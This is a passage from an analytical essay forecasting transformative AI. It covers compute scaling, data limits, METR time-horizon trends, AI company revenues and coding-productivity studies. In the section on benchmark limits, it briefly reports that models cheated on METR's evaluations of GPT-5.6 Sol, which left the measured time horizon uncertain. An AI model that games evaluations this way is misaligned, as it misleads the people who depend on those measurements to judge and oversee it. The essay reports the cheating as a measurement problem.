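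*Slowdown After 2028* describes experiments in which trained models did better than their base models when each had only a few attempts. The base models overtook them after somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the benchmark. So the trained models had lost the ability to solve some problems that their base models occasionally got right. Changing the training method or training for longer barely moved the crossing point, and more training sometimes made it come earlier. In a separate experiment, fine-tuning ordinary models on just 1,000 worked examples of reasoning made them perform about as well as models trained with reinforcement learning, which is easier to explain if they already had the ability to reason this way.

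Nesov inferred that a base model's score at the crossing point might limit what any amount of later training could achieve. Such a limit would be severe, because base models were still unreliable at many important tasks even with 400 attempts. But Nesov also cited AlphaZero as evidence that reinforcement learning can create abilities with enough compute, and expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028.

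Developers have since used far more compute, and the mathematics results are hard to reconcile with a low ceiling. In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved 25 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems that Epoch AI commissioned. The writer at 80,000 Hours forecast in August 2025 that the score would reach 32 per cent by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. By September 2026 models had already saturated the benchmark, and GPT-6 Astra had also saturated a harder tier of problems. Epoch then assembled 50 unsolved research problems whose solutions a computer can check, and AI had solved six by September.

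These results do not show which part of the process produced the gains. The base models improved over the same period, and the systems that solved open problems also reasoned for far longer than any model in the 2025 experiments. Repeating the pass@k test on a 2026 base model would help, but developers seldom release such models. For forecasting, it matters more that better base models, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have together taken performance well past the level at which the experiments suggested it might stop. But the results come from a field with checkable answers, so it is unclear how well the method works elsewhere.

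### Running out of text

Nesov's other doubt was that pretraining would use up the world's text. A training run takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters is r, then D = r × N, and the number of tokens the run needs is:

D = √(C × r / 6)

The 2022 Chinchilla study found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters was about 20. Meta later measured 40 for Llama 3, using a different dataset and far more compute. Both figures are for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models are sparse, using only a small part of the network for each token. They need less compute than dense models to reach the same quality, but more data. The best ratio is about three times that of a dense model at a sparsity of one in eight, and about six times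 at one in 32.

| Training run | Share of parameters in use | Tokens per parameter in use | Tokens needed | How text might cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2026) | 1 in 8 | 120 | 280 trillion | 46 trillion tokens, read 6 times |
| 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP (2026) | 1 in 32 | 240 | 400 trillion | 40 trillion tokens read 5 times cover half |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (2028) | 1 in 32 | 240 | 1,400 trillion | 100 trillion tokens, read 14 times |

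Common Crawl, a very large public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, much of them junk. Recent open models such as Qwen 3 trained on 36 to 40 trillion. An earlier study found that training on the same text up to about five times works nearly as well as training on that much new text, and that up to 15 passes remain somewhat useful. Nesov therefore thought the 2026 run was just about manageable and expected the 2028 run to go badly.

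One commenter worried that the situation was worse, because the largest datasets already repeat the same facts many times in different words, so a second pass through them might add little. Nesov replied that repeating good text can still be better than adding poor text, and that loss in the study kept falling for up to 60 passes.

The data shortage expected in 2028 has become smaller, partly because the training runs expected that year are smaller. If half of the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP that Nesov now expects for 2028 went to reinforcement learning, pretraining with the other half at the same sparsity would need about 630 trillion tokens, or 100 trillion read six times. Reinforcement learning also generates data. A model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, and its developer can keep the correct solutions to train the next model. 80,000 Hours thinks this largely solves the data bottleneck. That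 is convincing for mathematics and code, where a computer can reject bad solutions. For work that can't be checked automatically, developers still depend mostly on what people have written.

### The case that the threshold is near

The best evidence for a near threshold comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives models tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure.

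Horizons doubled about every seven months before 2024 and have doubled about every four months since. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year and the second by 8. Even people close to the work have underestimated this progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By September the best models had passed 16 hours, close to the length of the longest tasks in the set. At 80 per cent reliability they could complete tasks of about three hours.

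METR published its latest results on 20 November in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and some abilities continued to improve exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Earlier that month, in a separate evaluation, METR (2026) had judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

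AI has also advanced in practical software work, finding security flaws that human experts had missed for decades. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

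If this trend continues from 16 hours in October 2026, doubling every four months, models would reach tasks that take a person a month in late 2027 and tasks that take a year in early 2029. A working month is about 167 hours, which is log₂(167 ÷ 16) = 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is log₂(2,000 ÷ 16) = 7.0 doublings.

The result depends heavily on the starting point and the pace. The last row of the table starts from 12 minutes, an estimate of the length of tasks that models can do with 80 per cent reliability in OpenAI's own research.

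| Horizon in autumn 2026 | Month-long, doubling every 4 months | Year-long, doubling every 4 months | Month-long, doubling every 7 months | Year-long, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (METR tasks, 50% success) | late 2027 | early 2029 | late 2028 | late 2030 |
| 3 hours (METR tasks, 80% success) | late 2028 | late 2029 | early 2030 | early 2032 |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's own work, 80% success) | end of 2029 | early 2031 | mid-2032 | mid-2034 |

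If effective compute grows twelvefold a year throughout, it will have increased by 2.5 orders of magnitude by the earliest projected date for year-long tasks and by more than eight by the latest. By the end of 2029, it would have increased by about 3.5 orders of magnitude. An increase of 2.5 orders of magnitude fits the near-threshold scenario, while an increase of more than eight would take years of further growth, which someone would have to fund.

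All of these dates assume that the trend continues, but the four-month pace may not last. The early 2026 post *METR Time Horizons* attributed it to the rapid growth of reinforcement learning from a small base, and predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. Reinforcement learning now takes up most training compute, yet no slowdown had appeared by November. Perhaps other sources of improvement, including AI's own contribution to AI research, have replaced that growth. The dates also assume that each doubling of task length remains about as hard as the last. Some forecasters think later doublings will be easier, because a model that can manage a month-long project has already learned most of what a year-long one requires.

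The largest assumption is that a model that succeeds at year-long tasks like METR's would be transformative AI. 80,000 Hours more cautiously expects such a model to handle messier office work lasting several days or weeks, which would be close to AGI but short of it.

### The case that it is far

Sceptics can accept nearly all of this. They argue that most valuable work has no quickly checkable answer for reinforcement learning to reward, which is the reasoning behind the long future that 80,000 Hours describes. An engineer, for example, decides what to build, negotiates with colleagues and keeps a large system in mind for years. If coding takes half of an engineer's time and AI makes coding ten times faster, the engineer's output rises only 1.8-fold, because the other half of the work takes as long as before.

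In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's own researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In its evaluation of Mythos 5.2, METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was unsure.

Records from inside the companies show a similar gap. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46 per cent of research tasks that last two to four hours. OpenAI's automated intern may still be able to do some tasks that take days. The agents succeed at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but fail at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

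*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasters have been badly misled. Naam's ratios imply that the 80 per cent horizon for real work was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while extrapolations from METR's chart gave figures 33 and 41 times as long for the same models. Those extrapolations overstate the contrast, because Naam inferred them from a general index of AI ability. METR's measured figure of three hours is about 15 times OpenAI's. The 80 per cent standard is also harsh for real work, because nobody could meet it if one request in five were impossible or badly specified. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections that critics have raised.

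At 50 per cent reliability the gap is much smaller, with a horizon of roughly three hours on real work and over 16 hours on METR's tasks. If both doubled every four months, real work would be only about ten months behind. A constant lag would delay transformative AI but not put it out of reach. More worryingly, Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80 per cent reliability grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, but another year of this trend would be strong evidence that the threshold for transformative AI is distant.

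80,000 Hours replies that models are improving at messy work too, from a lower starting point. METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its original set. Judging a business plan is easier than writing one, so AI can grade attempts and provide a training signal for reinforcement learning, although this takes longer and uses more compute. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, dismissed AI's financial analysis in January 2026 as garbage after the first few sentences. By May he was describing agents that did in hours or days what had taken people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), which describes Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, is less encouraging.

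Another objection is that models learn poorly on the job. A new employee improves a lot over six months by making mistakes and being corrected. A model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so its only information about a particular workplace is what fits into its notes and the text it is processing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI will be unable to do most jobs until researchers solve this, which may take a breakthrough. Models can now at least work toward a goal for much longer. Fable 5 finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* in 50 hours from the images alone, about as fast as a person, whereas earlier Claude models were terrible at such games. 80,000 Hours thinks larger base models and longer working memory might be enough. But finishing a game that is the same for every player does not show that a model could learn the habits of a particular firm.

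Ege Erdil's *The case for multidecade AI timelines* (Epoch AI, 2025) combines several of these points. 80,000 Hours calls it probably the most influential case against near-term AGI. Erdil relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what people find easy is often hardest for machines. The abilities to perceive, move and act sensibly in a changing world evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution had almost no time to shape our ability to do algebra. Success at exams and proofs is therefore weak evidence of how much work is left, and the missing abilities may each need far more compute and data than the present boom can supply. Erdil also doubts that AI could quickly close the gap by automating its own research, because research depends on experiments as well as ideas.

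The results of 2026, with mathematics ahead of office work, fit the paradox well but fit Erdil's long timeline less well. One ability that sceptics expected to arrive late, carrying out a plan over many hours, arrived within four years of GPT-4, at least in software. If judgement and learning on the job improved as quickly, transformative AI would be years rather than decades away, but there are only a few months of data on either so far.

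### Why no benchmark gives the distance

METR's measurements are the most careful available, but they are already near the limit of what the tasks can measure. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the set METR used for most of 2026 take a person 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR (2026) introduced the task set in January, only 5 of its 31 long tasks had measured human times, and the rest had estimates.

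Cheating by models makes the numbers even less certain. METR's tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June gave a horizon of 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would move the dates in the table by five months at the faster pace and eight at the slower one. The reanalysis also could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which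 would bias the doubling time.

Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on the 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily with task length, which is mildly reassuring for the extrapolation. Nobody knows whether this continues for tasks that take a month or a year, because there are hardly any tasks of that length to test.

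No score on a set of tasks corresponds to the effect on the economy or science that makes AI transformative, so better measurements would still not identify the threshold. Models saturated FrontierMath years ahead of the forecast, but most offices work much as they did before. Benchmarks need tasks with a clear start, a clear end and a way to score the result, so they tend to leave out the work that sceptics consider decisive. METR's new judgement tasks are an attempt to include that work, but no model has yet produced a useful evaluation, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

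## When AI revenue pays for the next round of scaling

The self-funding scenario depends on a loop in which more compute makes a model more capable, customers pay more for it, and the developer spends the money on more compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (Josh You and Lynette Bye, 2026) calls this the compute feedback loop. How fast it can run depends mainly on how much extra revenue each increase in compute brings in.

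### A simple model of the loop

The elasticity of revenue with respect to compute, e, is the percentage by which revenue rises when compute rises by 1 per cent. Suppose a developer spends a constant share of its revenue on compute, so that spending grows as fast as revenue. Let g and h be the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors of compute and hardware price-performance. If price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year, h is ln 1.4, or 0.336.

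The compute a developer can buy is its spending multiplied by the compute each dollar buys, so the logarithmic growth rates add up:

g = e × g + h

Solving for g gives:

g = h / (1 − e)

This is an illustration of how the loop works, and nobody has measured e well enough to use it as a forecast.

| Elasticity (e) | Yearly growth in revenue and budgets | Yearly growth in compute, hardware improving 1.4-fold | Yearly growth in compute, hardware improving 1.2-fold |
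|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.4-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 0.25 | 1.1-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 2.0-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 0.73 | 2.5-fold | 3.5-fold | 2.0-fold |
| 0.8 | 3.8-fold | 5.4-fold | 2.5-fold |

(The revenue column assumes 1.4-fold hardware improvement.)

If e is zero, better models bring in no extra revenue and compute grows only as fast as hardware improves, which is the waiting-for-hardware scenario. An e of 0.73 reproduces the 3.55-fold yearly growth that Nesov calculated for 2022 to 2026. Near the top of the range, small differences in e change the growth rate greatly. At 0.9 the formula gives 29-fold growth a year, which no chip factory could supply.

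For any e below 1, the loop multiplies hardware progress but cannot replace it. If price-performance stopped improving, h would be zero and compute would eventually stop growing. The last column shows how much a hardware slowdown would reduce compute growth, even in an industry with healthy revenue.

When e reaches 1, the formula no longer applies because there is no steady growth rate. Each increase in compute then brings in enough money to pay for another at least as large in percentage terms, so growth can continue even if hardware doesn't improve. Above 1, growth speeds up until a shortage of chips, power or customers lowers e again.

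The model leaves out delays. A large data centre takes about two years to build, so today's revenue pays for compute that arrives later. With this delay, growth in each round is e times the growth in the previous round, plus h. An industry growing 3.55-fold a year whose elasticity fell to 0.5 would grow about 2.6-fold a year in the next round, 2.3-fold in the one after and 2.1-fold in the third. With two years to a round, most of a decade could pass before growth settled near 2.0-fold, so a weak loop could be mistaken for a strong one for years.

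This scenario also leaves out outside capital. A developer that raises money can spend more on compute than it earns, but doubling the share of revenue it spends on compute doubles its compute only once. The growth rate would rise permanently only if that share kept rising, with investors supplying ever larger multiples of revenue.

Better algorithms, however, lower the elasticity needed for a given rate of growth. If revenue responds to effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency improves at logarithmic rate a, the formula becomes g = (h + e × a) / (1 − e). With the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that 80,000 Hours uses, an elasticity of 0.39 is enough for 3.55-fold growth in compute.

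### The economic feedback condition

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put the same loop into a more general model. They ask when AI progress would accelerate without growth in outside inputs such as the number of human researchers. Most of the paper is about AI speeding up AI research, but section 2.6 adds an economic loop, in which more capable AI raises output and the extra output pays for compute and data. Output can mean an economy's GDP or a single AI company's revenue.

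In this notation, ε(Y,C) is the percentage change in Y caused by a 1 per cent change in C. C stands for capability, and compute is represented by three other letters, depending on how it is used.

| Elasticity | What responds | To what |
|---|---|---|
| ε(Y,C) | Output or revenue | AI capability |
| ε(C,T) | Capability | Training compute |
| ε(C,D) | Capability | Data |
| ε(C,A) | Capability | Algorithmic efficiency |
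| ε(Ȧ,C) | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Capability of the AI helping with research |
| ε(Ȧ,A) | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Efficiency already reached |
| ε(Ȧ,E) | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Compute for experiments |
| ε(Ȧ,K) | Pace of algorithmic improvement | Compute for running AI on research tasks |

Progress accelerates by itself if these three terms add up to more than 1:

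- AI improving its own algorithms: ε(Ȧ,C) × ε(C,A) / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))
- Revenue buying training compute and data: ε(Y,C) × [ε(C,T) + ε(C,D)]
- Revenue buying compute for research: ε(Y,C) × ε(C,A) × [ε(Ȧ,E) + ε(Ȧ,K)] / (1 − ε(Ȧ,A))

In the simple model, e is ε(Y,C) × ε(C,T), the response of revenue to capability multiplied by the response of capability to training compute. Capability cancels out of that product, so e does not depend on the choice of capability benchmark. If the whole middle term exceeds 1, progress accelerates through purchases of compute and data alone, without the other two terms. This condition corresponds to e exceeding 1 in the simple model.

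A loop too weak to produce acceleration alone can still do so in combination with others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research term is 0.4, the term for training compute and data is 0.5, and the term for research compute is 0.2. Each is below 1, but they add up to 1.1. A developer's revenue could therefore matter even if AI's contribution to its own research is the main source of acceleration.

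The condition also assumes that purchases of compute rise one for one with output, as they do with the fixed share in the simple model. This is reasonable for a company too small to affect the price of chips. It was doubtful for the whole industry in 2026, when rising demand drove up rents and each extra dollar bought less compute.

Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate the economic terms. The full condition needs five elasticities that the simpler research loop does not, and they calibrate only the research loop, partly because they expect wider economic loops to be slower. However, they consider it self-evident that AI companies already use growing revenue to buy more chips.

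Their distinction between narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, and broad ones, which raise output, suggests one way the economic loop could fail. If more compute improved mainly the narrow ones, as in the long future that 80,000 Hours describes, ε(C,T) would look high on benchmarks, but revenue would barely grow.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, according to You and Bye, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. Few technology companies with over $1 billion in revenue have ever doubled it in a year. These two also grew faster as they became larger, whereas companies' growth normally slows.

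You and Bye consider two explanations. Coding agents may have become useful enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 to set off a burst of growth that will fade. OpenAI's revenue slowed in a similar way, growing more than tenfold after ChatGPT and then only threefold in 2024. Alternatively, each new level of ability may open another market, in which case growth can continue for as long as the models improve.

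| Run rate | Anthropic | OpenAI | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | about $21 billion | $30 billion |
| July–August 2026 | $65 billion | over $40 billion | $105 billion |
| End of October 2026 | $81 billion | about $50 billion | about $131 billion |

The last row comes from newer reports. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* that Anthropic's run rate rose from about $71 billion in late September to $81 billion at the end of October. The combined figure grew by about a quarter in roughly three months, or about 2.4-fold a year, down from an annual pace of more than sixfold in the first eight months of 2026.

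Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to publish before selling shares to the public in November, contains actual revenue as well as run rates. Revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent to 47 per cent. It was also the first quarter in which Anthropic added fewer dollars of revenue than in the previous one, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic, First Read*. Still, if revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, it would be 4.6 times as high after a year.

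Existing customers supplied much of the growth. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend about nine times as much. The number of customers paying at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900.

Anthropic's revenue rose 47 per cent in the third quarter, but its operating expenses rose 65 per cent, so an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic blamed $5.0 billion of extra compute rented at short notice, which cost much more than compute under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without the donations and stock-based pay, it still made an operating profit, but its margin fell from 19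 per cent to 15 per cent.

Epoch reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. This is a little under 60 per cent of revenue, a large share to put towards the next round, though some of the compute serves customers instead of training models. The company has also needed a great deal of outside money. Before the share sale, PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, calculated that Anthropic had used $126.8 billion of capital without producing any cumulative free cash flow, the cash left over after investment.

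OpenAI depends much more on investors. It ended November with a revenue run rate of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 per cent below its own plan, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown 50 per cent between the second and third quarters, and OpenAI lost $13.5 billion on its operations in the latest quarter, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). A $50 billion run rate is $12.5 billion a quarter, so OpenAI was spending more than two dollars for each dollar it earned.

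Two months of flat revenue is a short record, and the figures come from anonymous sources. OpenAI told *Fortune* that its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter and that advertising is growing fast. It also has about $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at the $45 billion in cash it expects to use this year. But the plateau came just after the release of its new flagship, GPT-6.2, and in the simple model better AI raises revenue. GPT-6.2 had record test scores, but customers disliked some aspects of it and did not increase their spending. OpenAI has also struggled to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering its target.

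### How the two companies count revenue

Comparing $81 billion with $50 billion slightly exaggerates Anthropic's lead, because the two companies count some sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists Amazon's cut as an expense. On certain sales through partners such as Microsoft, OpenAI records only the part it keeps. Accountants accept both methods, depending on which company is responsible to the customer. OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 6 to 10 per cent, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). That would reduce Anthropic's October run rate from $81 billion to between $73 billion and $76 billion.

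The choice of method also affects margins, because the same profit is a smaller percentage of revenue when revenue includes the cloud company's cut. Revenue without that cut is the better guide to how much Anthropic can put toward the next round of scaling, since Anthropic cannot spend what Amazon keeps.

The companies also annualize their revenue differently. Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12, as Ehsan (2026) explains in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot and a quiet holiday period can lower it. Four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is only about $68 billion, compared with the $81 billion run rate. OpenAI combines subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage, according to Landymore, but it has not published the method. Anthropic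 warns in its prospectus that its run rate growth will slow, possibly sharply.

### How strong the loop has been

OpenAI's history gives a crude estimate of e. Its revenue run rate grew about 3.1-fold in the year to August 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that its computing power grew fourfold in 2025. Dividing the logarithm of 3.1 by the logarithm of 4 gives an e of about 0.8, which is enough for 5.4-fold growth in compute in the simple model.

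That is almost certainly too high, because it credits compute with everything that happened in that time. Algorithms improved, the company launched new products, and many people began paying for abilities that the models already had. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, OpenAI's effective compute grew twelvefold and the elasticity falls to 0.45. Even then, the version of the formula that includes algorithmic progress allows compute to grow about 4.5-fold a year. Revenue growth also drove compute growth, since OpenAI had to buy chips to serve its paying customers.

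A single company's elasticity can be much higher than the industry's, because some of the revenue from a better model comes from rivals' customers. Anthropic added about $10 billion to its run rate in October while OpenAI's stayed flat, though no public figures show how much of that came from customers switching. If developers must scale up just to keep their market share, each will get a strong return on its own spending while the industry's overall return is weaker. The industry's combined revenue is therefore a better test of the self-funding scenario than the leading company's sales.

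You and Bye's distinction between progress and diffusion also affects the estimate. If models stopped improving, revenue from diffusion (new customers for existing abilities) would keep coming in for a while, though it usually slows after a few years. They argue that if combined revenue passed $300 billion a year in 2027 and progress then stopped, AI would still eventually become a trillion-dollar industry. Diffusion can pay for a round or two of scaling, but e will fall once most of the likely customers have signed up, unless new abilities keep opening new markets.

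### Where growth of 2.35-fold a year leads

According to Nesov's figures, the cost of the largest training system grew by a factor of 2.35 a year from 2024 to 2026. If developers pay for that growth out of a fixed share of revenue, revenue must grow at the same rate.

| Year (August) | Combined revenue at 2.35-fold growth | Share of $30 trillion in pay for cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $105 billion | 0.4% |
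| 2027 | $247 billion | 0.8% |
| 2028 | $580 billion | 2% |
| 2029 | $1.4 trillion | 5% |
| 2030 | $3.2 trillion | 11% |

Revenue passes $1 trillion in the spring of 2029 and $3 trillion in the summer of 2030. The $30 trillion is a round guess at the world's yearly pay for cognitive work. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, workers receive about half of it, and the table assumes that half of their pay is for cognitive work.

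Firms could plausibly spend two or three per cent of that pay on AI in 2028. Eleven per cent in 2030 is harder to reach, because customers buy AI partly to save money. If AI companies charged a fifth of the wages for the work their models took over, earning $3 trillion would mean taking over work that now costs $15 trillion, half of the total. AI would then be close to the transformative threshold. If they could charge half of the wages, the figure would be $6 trillion, a fifth of the total. Some revenue would also come from work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

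Another two years of the same growth would take revenue to nearly $18 trillion in 2032. Like capital expenditure, revenue cannot keep growing at this speed for long unless AI changes the whole economy. In a calculation they call very naive, You and Bye find that revenue tripling each year would reach the size of today's world economy in about six years.

The growth of past companies suggests that AI revenue growth is likely to slow. The largest firms have annual sales in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and mature technology giants have recently grown 20 to 30 per cent a year. Split equally, $1 trillion in 2029 would give OpenAI and Anthropic $500 billion each, which would put both among the world's largest companies by sales. Nvidia has come close to the required pace at a similar scale, since its data-centre sales more than doubled in the past year. But Nvidia sells to the AI industry,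 so its growth comes from the same spending that AI revenue has to justify and is weak evidence of how much ordinary customers will pay.

Revenue can come from more than these two companies. An estimate cited by You and Bye has the whole generative AI market nearing $200 billion a year, and Google can pay for training out of its advertising profits. Counting more companies makes $1 trillion easier to reach, but the money would be split among more developers, each paying for its own training runs.

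### What weakens the loop

Price competition lowers the elasticity e by letting customers keep more of the benefit from better models. Suppose ten times as much compute made AI useful for five times as much work. At constant prices, revenue would rise fivefold, so e would be 0.7 and compute would grow 3.1-fold a year in the simple model. If competition halved the price over the same period, revenue would rise only 2.5-fold, so e would be 0.4 and compute would grow 1.8-fold a year.

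The effect on Anthropic has been modest so far. Nolan reports that lower prices on new models and contract discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue rose by $5.4 billion, about a tenth less than the $6.0 billion it would have risen without them.

Open models, which anyone may download and run, could do more damage. Once a free model can do a task well enough, a developer can charge little more than the cost of computing for that task. It earns a good margin only on tasks that free models cannot do well enough, so its revenue depends on its lead over them as well as on how capable its best model is. Forlini reports that Amazon released its first open model, Ergo, in early December to a good reception, and that Google's Neon model is taking market share. Neither has been available long enough to affect any company's published accounts.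 Anthropic grew throughout 2026 despite free competitors, which suggests that many businesses will pay well for the best available model, at least for difficult work.

Long contracts make a slowdown in revenue more dangerous. By November, Anthropic had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $451.6 billion due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). If revenue stayed at its October level, Anthropic would take in about $340 billion over that period and could not cover the bill even if it had no other expenses. If revenue grew 2.35-fold a year, it would take in $450 billion in about two years. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these obligations with customers who can leave at any time. The contracts keep compute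 growing through a weak year, which would not happen in the simple model, but they also mean that a weak year could cause a financial crisis. The owners of the data centres also face a break-even problem.

Amazon and Alphabet own large stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing power, so part of what they invest comes back to them as cloud revenue. Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much of the demand would exist without the investment. Anthropic's own sales are still real, since they come from thousands of businesses, but part of the compute depends on the investors' confidence and might disappear if they lose it.

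Slow adoption delays revenue even when the models are good enough. Evidence from programming, where adoption has gone furthest, suggests that using AI also takes time to raise output. *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) examines more than 30 million code changes by about 160,000 developers. It estimates that AI wrote 29 per cent of new Python functions in the United States, but attributes only a 3.6 per cent increase in developers' output to AI.

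Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found much larger effects on activity and traced where those effects disappear. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and used Microsoft's internal records to see when each started using an AI tool. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools in private. To check that this method wasn't just picking up developers who were about to get busier, they also applied it to coding tools without AI.

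Commits (saved batches of code changes) rose by 40 per cent among developers who used AI only to complete lines of code. They rose by 140 per cent with agents that work alongside the developer, and by 180 per cent when developers also used agents that work alone. The increase was smaller at each step towards a finished product. Developers with all three kinds of tool produced 17 times as many lines of code and 2.8 times as many commits, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published 30 per cent more releases.

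Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, because people still review the code, decide what to build and prepare each release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor substitute for human attention. In a simplified version of their model, with a single stage and equal weight on code and human effort, 2.8 times as much code raises finished output by 24 per cent, and unlimited code raises it by only 26 per cent. If this is right, making agents better at writing code will add little until they can also take over reviewing it and deciding what to build.

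The researchers also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in most of them from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. Either many of the extra apps are poor or users have not yet found them, and the data cannot show which.

The study does not cover software that companies build for their own use, which may be where businesses gain most from AI. It measures quality only indirectly, and a count of releases does not reflect improvements in what each release contains. It came out in May 2026, so it does not include models released since then.

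A 30 per cent gain could still support a lot of revenue. If a programmer costs an employer $200,000 a year, 30 per cent more finished software is worth up to $60,000, so the employer could pay tens of thousands of dollars for AI and still profit. But AI companies charge largely for usage. An agent that writes 17 times as much code brings in more fees whether or not the code ships, so revenue can grow faster than the value customers receive. Anthropic's existing customers increased their spending about ninefold in a year. If finished output grows as slowly as Demirer and colleagues found, finance departments will not approve many more increases like that, and further ones will have to come from agents that can review work, make decisions and release software.

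## When scaling cannot pay for itself

OpenAI and Anthropic own little of the computing power they use, so the companies that build and own data centres bear much of the risk of disappointing AI revenue. They pay for buildings and chips before any customer uses them, and the chips lose most of their value within a few years.

### The break-even test

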